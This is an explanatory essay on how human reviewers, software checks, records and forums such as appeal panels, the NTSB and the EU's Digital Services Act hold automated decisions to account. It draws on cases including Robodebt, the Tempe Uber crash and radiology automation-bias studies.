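# Combining human and machine monitoring to hold automated decisions to account

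## Automated decisions and the checks placed on them

Benefits agencies, banks, trading firms and social media companies use software to make decisions that people once made, such as whether a claimant qualifies, a loan is approved, a trade goes through or a post stays up. The software is fast and cheap, but it gets some cases wrong, so organisations often add checks. A check may be another program, such as one that holds back unusually large payments, or a person, such as a caseworker who reads the file before a refusal goes out. Organisations combine the two in the hope that each will find errors the other misses, and that someone can be held accountable for the errors that remain.

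### What makes a decision automated

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a transaction that software makes or effectively determines. The software may follow fixed rules or use machine learning. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds. One of its cases is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax-office income data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices over discrepancies without adequate human review.

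Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a narrower definition. Under its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated in March 2026, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information in some way. If a shop chooses in advance which payment cards to take, the shop has made the decision and its till only applies the rule. An income ceiling that software applies mechanically to benefit claims might therefore fall outside the definition. The wider definition suits questions of accountability better, because a badly written rule can harm a claimant as much as a badly trained model.

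A decision can count as solely automated even when a person formally makes it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter on recruitment tools, describes an employer whose software scores job applicants red, amber or green and shows the hiring manager each applicant's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, glances at the reds and rejects them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated because the manager only put the software's score into effect. Applicants scored green in the same hiring round got a human decision. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise.

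Under the ICO's draft guidance, the manager would have had a real part in the decisions only by reviewing each one before it took effect, weighing the relevant data, understanding the system's logic and limits, and having the authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Designing the system does not count either, because the designers finish their work before any particular applicant applies.

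In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the difficulty was whether a score could be a decision when somebody else grants or refuses the loan. The court held that it can be, if the lender draws "strongly" on it. So one organisation may make the automated decision while a person at another signs it off. On the same problem, the EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own, and to safeguard it accordingly.

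### Monitoring, oversight and control

Monitoring means comparing a system's decisions with a standard to find those that need action, and it can be done by people or software. Human oversight is monitoring by people who also have the understanding and the power to intervene. Control means stopping a decision, changing it or limiting in advance what it can be. For example, a chart of weekly refusals is a tool for monitoring. If a team leader can read the chart, recognise a problem and suspend the software, the agency has human oversight. A payment ceiling built into the software is a form of control that works even when nobody is watching.

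In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that the power to intervene requires both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control over the system to carry it out. Organisations can easily supply one without the other, as when a supervisor has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it, or an analyst spots a fault but can only write a memo about it.

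Sources define "oversight" and "control" differently enough to mislead readers. For the EDPS, oversight includes the ability to intervene and matters most in real time, before a decision takes effect. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) treats most of this as control, which happens before or during operation. It uses oversight mainly for what comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. A caseworker who stops a wrong refusal before it goes out is therefore exercising oversight under the EDPS's definition, but something much closer to control under Manheim and Homewood's. They class an appeal to a human reviewer as remedial oversight. Usage is also inconsistent outside AI. They cite a 2017 review by Cullen and Brennan of writing on company boards, which found that some definitions use control, monitoring and oversight interchangeably.

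Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if it is defined as the machinery alone, but is a working part of it if the definition includes the inspector. Both descriptions are accurate, and management chooses between them. Manheim and Homewood ask the organisation to state how it supervises the system and what the supervision is for.

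### In, on and over the loop

A second set of terms describes people's roles in relation to the software. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* watches the system and steps in on exceptions. A person *over the loop* sets the rules or objectives and reviews overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a drawback to each role. Approving each case gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and at high volume it turns into rubber-stamping. Watching for exceptions keeps decisions fast but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing results works at any volume but finds harm to individuals late. The book advises combining the roles according to the stakes, for example by requiring individual approval above a certain sum or for vulnerable people.

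The spatial picture leaves the border between *in* and *on* the loop rather vague. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead distinguishes them by whether the decision would go out if the person did nothing. A person in the loop is a gate, because the decision cannot go out without them, while a person on the loop is a switch that can stop a decision that would otherwise go out. For example, one office sends no letter until an officer clicks "approve", while another sends every letter at five o'clock unless an officer stops it. The two officers may look at the same screens for the same time, but if both are off sick, the first office builds up a backlog and the second sends every letter, including those with errors.

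A compulsory sign-off therefore puts a person in the loop, even if it has become routine, but that person is not necessarily overseeing anything. Baum and Laux say that an officer who clicks without judging is not an overseer. They also reserve "oversight" for people on the loop, because they consider anyone whose click the process needs to be part of the process. That is a choice of definition, and a caseworker who studies each file and can refuse to sign surely oversees the software in the ordinary sense. Even so, Baum and Laux have a sound practical concern that people who help run a process are poorly placed to judge it, so they want an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation.

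The scheme counts people over the loop as *on* the loop rather than giving them a separate category. They are either reviewers who examine past decisions or rule-setters who fix the limits beforehand. Neither can intervene in an individual case as it happens, but both influence the process and therefore later claimants.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor altogether. They argue that it made sense for remotely operated machines, where sensors sent information back and instructions returned to the motors, but that a system that decides on loans or benefits has no such return path. In their view, the metaphor now only makes a system sound safe, which lets a supplier advertise a "human in the loop" without disclosing what the human does. They call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. The hiring manager who glanced at the red applicants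 supports their argument, since that manager was in the loop by anyone's definition. But the three positions are still useful for describing what happens by default when nobody acts. They don't specify what the person can see, how much time the person has, or whether an objection changes the outcome, so an organisation that reports only the position leaves out most of what matters.

### Three time scales of oversight

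The framework of Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, starts by separating a task from its oversight. In one of their examples, the task is to find bleeding in a head scan. That task includes the software that marks suspect regions, the radiologists who use it, and the hospital's protocols. Oversight covers this whole arrangement, including the people, and has its own staff, tools and rules. Its staff might include a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and safety officers who watch for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy.

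They then divide oversight into at least three kinds.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs and tries to halt, change or override them before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the software's report on a particular patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation so that future cases go better. A designer notices that accuracy has drifted and eventually retrains the model.
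- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

Dividing oversight into three kinds matters because some faults, such as unequal treatment of two groups, may not show in any single file but may be clear in a month's totals. Findings from one kind of oversight are also used in the others. A radiologist can override a recurring mistake each time it appears, but only someone with access to the model can remove the cause. The framework therefore provides for escalation, which means passing the matter to a person who can deal with it. The framework also assigns roles, and one person may hold several. For example, a radiologist who uses the software and corrects it takes part in both the task and its real-time oversight.

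"Time scale" fits the compliance role least well, since its purpose distinguishes it more than its speed. Support for the framework is also still mostly conceptual. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this usefully exposed a risk that it would be unclear how responsibility was divided between two designated overseers. But they define oversight as effective when it makes harm rarer or less severe, and completing a template cannot measure that.

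Gaube and colleagues call each of their three kinds a layer. In safeguard design, the word more narrowly means one of several checks, each with its own information, power to act and way of failing. A single time scale can contain several such layers.

### A benefits agency with six checks

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses software to decide who qualifies for a payment and how much they get. The software makes 100,000 decisions a month, and 2,000 of them are wrong, so some claimants get too little or nothing and others get too much. The agency does not know which ones are wrong. It can place six checks around the software, in this order.

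| Check | Who or what does it | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Software | Before the decision | Return a claim with missing or impossible data |
| Machine monitor | Software | After the decision, before it takes effect | Block, flag or record a suspicious decision |
| Caseworker | Agency employee | Before the decision takes effect | Approve or change a decision that the monitor passes on |
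| Quality sample | Agency reviewers | Some weeks later | Estimate the error rate and prompt repairs |
| Appeal | Appeal panel | After the claimant objects | Overturn the decision |
| Outside audit | Independent auditor | At long intervals | Examine the software and the other five checks |

At five minutes a file, caseworkers would need more than 8,000 hours a month to read all 100,000 files, the work of over fifty full-time staff. The agency therefore has the machine monitor select cases for them. According to the EDPS, a welfare system should hand over cases such as those where income records conflict with the income a claimant has declared. A person is in the loop only for the selected cases. Under the ICO's test, the rest would remain solely automated, however carefully caseworkers review the files they do see.

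A later check of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would include about 20 of the 2,000 wrong ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but it leaves about 1,980 claimants with a wrong decision that no reviewer has looked at. The EDPS objects to sampling in high-volume welfare systems because review comes after the decision has taken effect and people outside the sample may never learn of an error. An appeal can correct a single decision, but only if the claimant suspects a mistake and objects, and someone who received too much has little reason to object. Appeals also fit awkwardly into the three time scales, because they concern a single decision, as real-time oversight does, but come after the harm. The quality sample is clearly systemic, and the outside audit is mostly a matter of compliance.

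An agency that runs all six checks still faces three questions. The first is whether the checks make anyone accountable, so that a particular official or body must explain a wrong refusal to someone who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. The second is how the checks relate to assurance, the work of producing and assessing evidence that justifies an outsider's confidence in the system and its safeguards. The third is what the agency would lose or gain if it removed the caseworkers and left all the checking of individual decisions to software.

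## What accountability requires beyond monitoring

Accountability begins with an official's explanation of what went wrong, and somebody must be entitled to demand it. A benefits agency can find a wrong refusal, correct it and tell nobody. Its monitoring has worked, but no official has had to explain why the software refused the claim, how many other people it wrongly refused, or why the fault lasted as long as it did.

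### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be an official or an organisation. A forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament, a professional tribunal or even a journalist.

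Bovens divides the process into three stages. Suppose a claimant takes the benefits agency to an appeal panel. The agency first gives the panel information, such as the data it held, the rule it applied and its reasons for refusing the claim. The panel then questions the agency, perhaps asking why the software treated a missing payslip as proof of undeclared income. Finally, the panel judges the refusal and may order back payment or publicly criticise the rule.

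Scholars disagree about the last stage. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens insists on the *possibility* of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The forum doesn't have to punish anyone or impose the consequences itself. In many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, can expose bad administration but cannot order a remedy, so parliament has to press the minister. Bovens also counts informal consequences such as bad publicity.

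This definition excludes several things that organisations often call accountability. An agency that publishes its error rate is being transparent, which helps a forum but does not create one. An agency that consults claimants before it buys software is inviting participation. A payment ceiling in the software is a form of control, and nobody has to justify anything when it operates. Most monitoring is also a form of control. When a caseworker stops a wrong refusal, the agency has not yet accounted for that decision to anyone.

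An agency usually answers to several forums at once, and each asks a different question. A court asks whether a refusal was lawful, an auditor asks whether a scheme wasted money, a parliamentary committee asks who approved it, and a professional body asks whether a particular employee met its standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. It matters when designing a monitoring system, because a log that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a claimant's lawyer.

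Lindberg objects that the vocabulary of actors and forums adds little to older definitions and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power. He counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages in the literature, so his complaint about clutter is fair. But the definition is useful for automated decisions because it requires an organisation to name the actor, the forum and the possible consequences, and many descriptions of "accountable" software omit all three. The definition is also easy to meet. Bovens treats the quality of an arrangement as a separate matter, and even a timid, poorly funded panel could qualify.

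### From a detected error to an account

Organisations often present monitoring as if it produced accountability by itself. The argument only works with four premises, which they seldom spell out.

1. **Detection:** the checks find the wrong decisions.
2. **Recording:** the organisation keeps enough evidence to reconstruct how each one came about.
3. **Tracing:** the evidence leads to a person or body that had the power to prevent it.
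4. **Forum:** that person or body must answer to somebody who can question, judge and bring about consequences.

If detection fails, the agency can truthfully say it knows of few errors, and affected claimants may not know they have anything to complain about. If recording fails, correcting an error erases the evidence of it. A caseworker who notices a misread payslip and types in the right figure has helped one claimant, but if the new figure overwrites the old one, an auditor will see no sign of the error.

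A tracing failure is harder to spot because there is usually somebody to name. The agency blames the supplier, the supplier says it built what the agency ordered, and both point to the caseworker who clicked "approve". If the forum is missing, everyone inside the agency may know exactly what happened and who allowed it, but the matter ends with an internal memo.

Losses also accumulate from one step to the next. If each step succeeds for 90 per cent of the cases that reach it, the invented agency detects 1,800 of its 2,000 monthly errors, properly records 1,620, traces 1,458 and answers to a forum for about 1,312. More than a third of the errors never lead to an account, although each step looks fairly reliable. The 90 per cent figure is made up, and in a real agency the losses would probably be concentrated in certain types of claim, because errors in an unusual type may be hard both to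 detect and to document.

Monitoring mostly detects problems and records part of what happens. An agency can also be held to account without it, for instance when a claimant sues and the court orders the agency to hand over its files. But courts hear few cases and hear them late, so lawsuits alone would hold an agency to account for very little of what its software does.

### What to record before, during and after a decision

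Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process reviewable if its records let somebody assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the body reached it properly. For example, they ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant, and actually made the decision rather than handing it to somebody else. Judges can often answer such questions without knowing what the official was thinking, and Cobbe and colleagues think reviewers can often assess automated decisions without a full explanation of the machine-learning model.

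That goes against much of the technical research on explaining models' outputs. An explanation might show that income data counted heavily against a claimant, but it won't show that a manager bought the software to cut costs, that a consultant warned about the income data, or that caseworkers had ninety seconds per file. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records from four stages, beginning long before any claimant applies. For the benefits agency, the records might look like this.

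| When | Stage | What the agency records | What a forum can then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Commissioning | The purpose of the software, the process it replaces, the assessment of its risks, the supplier's contract | Who approved this, and what did they know? |
| Before | Model building | The origin of the data, the options the designers rejected, the tests and their results | Did the designers know of the weakness? |
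| During | Decision-making | The data that went in, the result, the software version, the time, what the caseworker saw and did | What happened to this claimant? |
| After | Consequences | The letter, the stopped payment, later corrections | Who else did the fault affect? |
| After | Investigation | Audits, their findings, repairs, disclosures to outsiders | Did the agency act on what it learned? |

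Cobbe and colleagues group the consequences of a decision with decision-making itself, but the agency can only record them afterwards.

Some of these records concern choices that look technical. Developers of an American model that predicted reoffending said it was fair because, among black and white defendants with the same score, similar proportions reoffended. Critics called it unfair because, among defendants who did not reoffend, the model had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. In practice a model cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them. Cobbe and colleagues want that choice recorded so that others can dispute it.

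For the decision itself, they insist on records of what actually occurred, because an operating manual only describes what should occur and staff often work differently. For example, the hiring manager was supposed to review every applicant but only glanced at those marked red. A log of how long each application stayed open might have shown that the careful human decision described in the manual never happened.

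Suppliers can undermine accountability. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property. An agency that wants to answer a tribunal's questions therefore needs a contract that lets it inspect the software or compel the supplier to provide information. It has to negotiate these terms when it commissions the system, because by the time of the first lawsuit the supplier has little reason to agree to them.

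Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything and ask instead for records that are relevant to the likely forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. Full logs cost a lot to store, and they hold sensitive details about claimants that a thief or another government department might want. They can also overwhelm a forum with material, whether or not the organisation intends this.

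The organisation chooses which records to keep before anyone knows which fault will matter. An organisation that expects questions about fraud will keep different records from one that expects questions about discrimination. It may leave out an embarrassing item on purpose, or it may never think to record it, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. They suggest that regulators help to define what reviewability requires in practice, which would reduce the organisation's discretion. They also accept that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

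### Naming who answers

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, August 2026) puts more weight on people than reviewability, which starts from the records and works towards the people. It reviews 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It condenses the results into a Layered Accountability Architecture Framework with four layers, each assigned to somebody who must answer for it.

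- **Foundation model and provenance:** the company that trained the model, and anyone who adapted it later, answer for what the model is and what data went into it.
- **Application logic and guardrails:** the developer and the organisation using the application answer for the documents it consults, its filters and the cases in which it must decline to respond.
- **Human oversight and review:** the organisation and the professional who checks the output answer for that check.
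- **Governance, audit and redress:** the organisation answers for allocating roles, investigating incidents and putting harm right.

These four layers are places where responsibility lies, not single checks. For all of them, Chaturvedi and colleagues require a record that lets an outsider reconstruct each decision, a named person for each override or sign-off, and monitoring that continues after launch.

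In their worked example, a doctor asks an application to summarise a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. The records identify the model version. The application retrieves medical guidelines, cites one for each claim and gives no definite answer about an uncertain risk. The doctor strikes out an unsupported sentence and notes why. A later audit finds that the application often gives no definite answer on the same point, and the hospital changes its configuration and offers redress to any patients who were harmed.

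The framework is most useful where it treats a technical setting as somebody's responsibility. Suppose the guidelines support three of the four claims in an answer, which gives it a score of 0.75. If the hospital has set the software to send anything below 0.85 to a human reviewer, the reviewer sees this answer. With a threshold of 0.7, it would skip review. Chaturvedi and colleagues want the organisation to record why it chose its threshold, because that choice determines how many errors get past the check and how many false alarms the reviewers must deal with. A forum that has only the reviewer's notes would never think to ask about the threshold.

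They also point out that a hospital can give orders to its own staff and change its own filters, but has no authority over the company that trained the model. It can choose another model, rely on its contract, or hope that regulation obliges the company to disclose what went wrong. They think this lack of authority is where accountability most often fails in practice. The Australian subsidy case had the same problem, though with a much smaller supplier.

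LAAF is still untested. Chaturvedi and colleagues call it a synthesis of the literature, and they rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality. They found few studies that tested whether oversight intercepts harmful outputs. The framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it would fit the benefits agency's files that reach a caseworker but not the tens of thousands of decisions that take effect without one. Chaturvedi and colleagues also map the framework onto the EU's AI Act, assuming that the Act's duties for high-risk systems have applied since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so much of the mapping describes duties that do not yet apply.

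### Tracing responsibility for the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Although the case did not involve a decision about benefits, it is a good test of tracing because there was little doubt about detection or recording. The car had logged its sensor readings, and a camera had filmed the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

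The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used those records to reconstruct the last seconds. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the history of her movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing.

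The software detected that the pedestrian was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator to respond. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. At 0.2 seconds before impact, a warning sounded and the car began to slow gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

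The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Other people had made the car depend so heavily on her attention:

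- Uber's designers had chosen the one-second delay, and had also ruled out hard braking that would only soften a collision.
- Uber had arranged, with Volvo's cooperation, for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The companies feared radar interference and conflicting brake commands. In simulations of the crash with that braking active, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
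- Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one.
- Supervisors could watch the videos of operators but rarely did. From April 2017 to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos, although she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.
- Arizona had no safety-focused procedure for approving such tests.

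The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with the state's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there. Tracing therefore succeeded in establishing the facts, since it identified several people and bodies with power over the outcome.

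The NTSB investigators could only make recommendations based on their findings. The agency does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking active, put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time, but any penalty had to come from other bodies, much as with an ombudsman.

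The criminal courts had that power. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company reached a settlement with members of the victim's family. But nobody who had designed the braking delay, removed the second operator or neglected the videos faced a criminal charge.

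When many people contribute to an outcome, outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He considers the individual approach the fairest, because it matches punishment to conduct. In the Tempe case, the criminal process judged only one person's contribution, so it lost most of the fairness that recommends this approach.

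### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what it did. That person then protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. Public discussion of both dwelt much more on the mistakes of operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

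The Tempe operator only partly fits Elish's description of people who are blamed for things they could barely influence, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She was not merely a scapegoat, but the concept does apply to how the blame was divided. Uber had built a system that needed constant attention from a person with almost nothing to do, and the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise machines become less attentive.

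In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends heavily on relationships between people, including colleagues who question one another and developers who listen to users. The paper is an opinion piece about professionals such as doctors and judges, but the point applies to operators too, since a second operator might have told the first to put the phone away.

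In a benefits agency, the caseworker is the most likely "crumple zone", the person blamed for an error they had little power to prevent. The log shows a name and a time beside "approved", so responsibility seems to have been fully traced. But the log may not show that the agency expected 200 approvals a day, that the screen hid the income records, or that a manager had discouraged overrides. An agency can test its own arrangements by asking whether each person who might be blamed had the information, time and authority to prevent the error. If not, the agency has to trace responsibility further, to whoever withheld any of these.

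### A forum by law: the Digital Services Act

Even perfect tracing achieves little if nobody has to answer for the decisions traced. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, tries to guarantee a forum where platforms must answer for one large class of automated decisions, those they make about users' posts and accounts. Platforms make too many of these decisions for people to check each one. In August 2025 TikTok said that automated systems found and took down about 85 per cent of the posts it removed for breaking its rules.

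The DSA imposes several duties on platforms, with exemptions for the smallest companies. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement gives the facts, the law or platform rule applied, whether automated means played a part, and how to object. This corresponds to Bovens's information stage. Otherwise, a user may see only that a post has vanished, and can hardly contest the decision without knowing the rule behind it.

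The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. A person who reported a post can also complain if the platform decided to leave it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and may not rely solely on automated means. That guarantees some human involvement, but the law sets no minimum time for staff to spend on a complaint.

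Users can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. The platform has to engage in good faith, and it normally pays the fees if the user wins. But the body cannot impose a binding settlement, so a platform can lose and still keep the post down. The user may go to court at any stage.

People do use these routes. By the European Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the two years to early 2026, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30 per cent. The independent bodies handled far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found against the platform in slightly more than half of the cases they closed.

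For individual posts, this largely satisfies the forum premise. A user gets reasons, can answer them, and has a fair chance of a reversal. The complaint system on its own would be a weak forum because the platform judges its own conduct, but users can also turn to the independent bodies and the courts. Serious consequences come from regulators, who can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. They do so for failures in how the platform runs its systems, such as an unusable complaint procedure, and a single wrong removal would not normally lead to a fine. Different bodies therefore question, judge and punish the platform, which Bovens's definition permits.

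Restoring a post corrects the error for one user, but nobody has to explain why the filter removed it or who set the filter's threshold. Regulators can ask such questions, but they need evidence of a pattern. Some of that evidence comes from reports in which platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, which matters because a filter that works well in English may do badly in Maltese. Independent auditors also examine the largest platforms. But a published error rate depends on how the platform looked for errors, and platforms may be tempted to use successful appeals as the count.

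### Why appeals undercount errors

Appeals can detect mistakes as well as remedy them. They can reveal mistakes that no internal check would find, because the person affected often knows something that the organisation doesn't. For example, a claimant knows that the payslip the software could not read shows three weeks' work, not three months'. But an appeal against a wrong decision succeeds only if the decision harmed somebody, that person realised it and took the trouble to object, and the reviewer recognised the mistake, so some errors are missed at each step.

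Suppose that 1,200 of the benefits agency's 2,000 wrong decisions in a month gave claimants too little or nothing, and 800 gave them too much. Nobody appeals against an overpayment. If one in ten of the underpaid claimants appeals, the panel receives 120 justified appeals. If it recognises four out of five of these as justified, it corrects 96 decisions, which is under 5 per cent of the agency's errors that month.

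The share of appeals that succeed is no better a guide, and it misleads in the opposite direction by making the error rate look too high. Suppose another 180 people appeal against decisions that were right, and the panel rejects all their appeals. It has then reversed 96 of the 300 decisions appealed, or 32 per cent. A newspaper might report that the software gets a third of its cases wrong, when the true figure is 2 per cent. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal than people without one, so appealed decisions are not a random sample. For the same reason, the Commission's figure of 30 per cent doesn't mean that platforms get 30 per cent of their moderation decisions wrong.

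The count also changes for reasons unrelated to the software. If the agency moves its appeal form to a page that is hard to find, and half of the claimants who would have appealed give up, the panel will correct 48 decisions a month instead of 96. The agency could then truthfully announce that it had halved the number of upheld appeals. If refusal letters gave better reasons, the count would rise, and an honest agency might appear to be getting worse.

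Claimants who are ill, read the language poorly or fear trouble with the authorities are less likely to appeal, however wrong the decision. If the software makes more mistakes about these people, appeals will not reveal the worst of its faults. In content moderation, appeals also miss harmful posts that a filter fails to catch and nobody reports, because there is no decision to challenge.

A reviewer can also repeat the original error. If the agency's rule treats irregular earnings incorrectly and the official hearing the appeal applies it to the same figures, the refusal will stand. Both the software and the appeal will then look sound in the statistics.

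Appeals give useful warnings. The agency can use a sudden rise in complaints from one town or about one type of income to decide where to look, and it may learn what went wrong from the claimants' letters. To learn how many decisions are wrong, the agency still needs its random quality sample. It also needs reviewers to check the sampled files against fresh evidence, because rereading the same faulty record will often lead to the same mistake.

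## What human reviewers catch and miss

Organisations that automate decisions often count on a person to catch the software's mistakes before they do harm. In the invented benefits agency, that person is the caseworker who reads the files the machine monitor selects. A caseworker can ring the claimant and learn something that isn't in any database, but may also approve a wrong refusal only because the software recommends it.

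### The conditions of meaningful review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective.

- **Causal power:** the person can change the outcome. A broken stop button, or an objection that management ignores by default, gives only the appearance of power.
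- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide what to do and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Someone who is exhausted lacks this, and so does someone whose job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions software could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

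To review a decision effectively, a caseworker needs the relevant facts, the ability to judge them, enough time, the authority to overrule the software, and a motive to use that authority. A shortage of time can undermine several of the other conditions. A caseworker who has to decide in ninety seconds can't read three months of payslips, and one whose chance to object expires before they finish reading can't change the result.

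Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, knowledge and self-control are also the usual conditions for holding somebody morally responsible. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. A caseworker who never had the facts or the authority to catch an error is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, even if their name is in the log. This definition of responsibility supports the complaint about moral crumple zones and leaves room to hold the agency responsible instead.

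The definition is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and reviewing a benefits claim have different requirements. An agency can use the conditions to identify what its caseworkers lack, but it still has to measure how many errors they catch.

When the conditions for effective review are not met, the reviewer usually keeps signing off on decisions anyway. The technology-policy researcher Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", where a person formally decides but mostly carries out the machine's recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) applies the term to advisory systems such as the one that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool.

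Careful officers would often agree with a tool that was usually right, so frequent agreement does not prove that the officers were rubber-stamping. To find out whether they would have disagreed when the tool was wrong, researchers need cases in which they know its advice is wrong, which experiments can supply.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes both kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission by approving an automated refusal that the payslip on the screen contradicts, and an error of omission by skipping a claim because no warning appeared beside it.

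Some of the clearest measurements come from radiology, where researchers can use scans with known answers. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale used to report how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. There was no such product, and the researchers controlled the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

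| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But the gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm, because good advice may have raised the scores in the middle column. A fairer comparison would be with the same doctors working alone.

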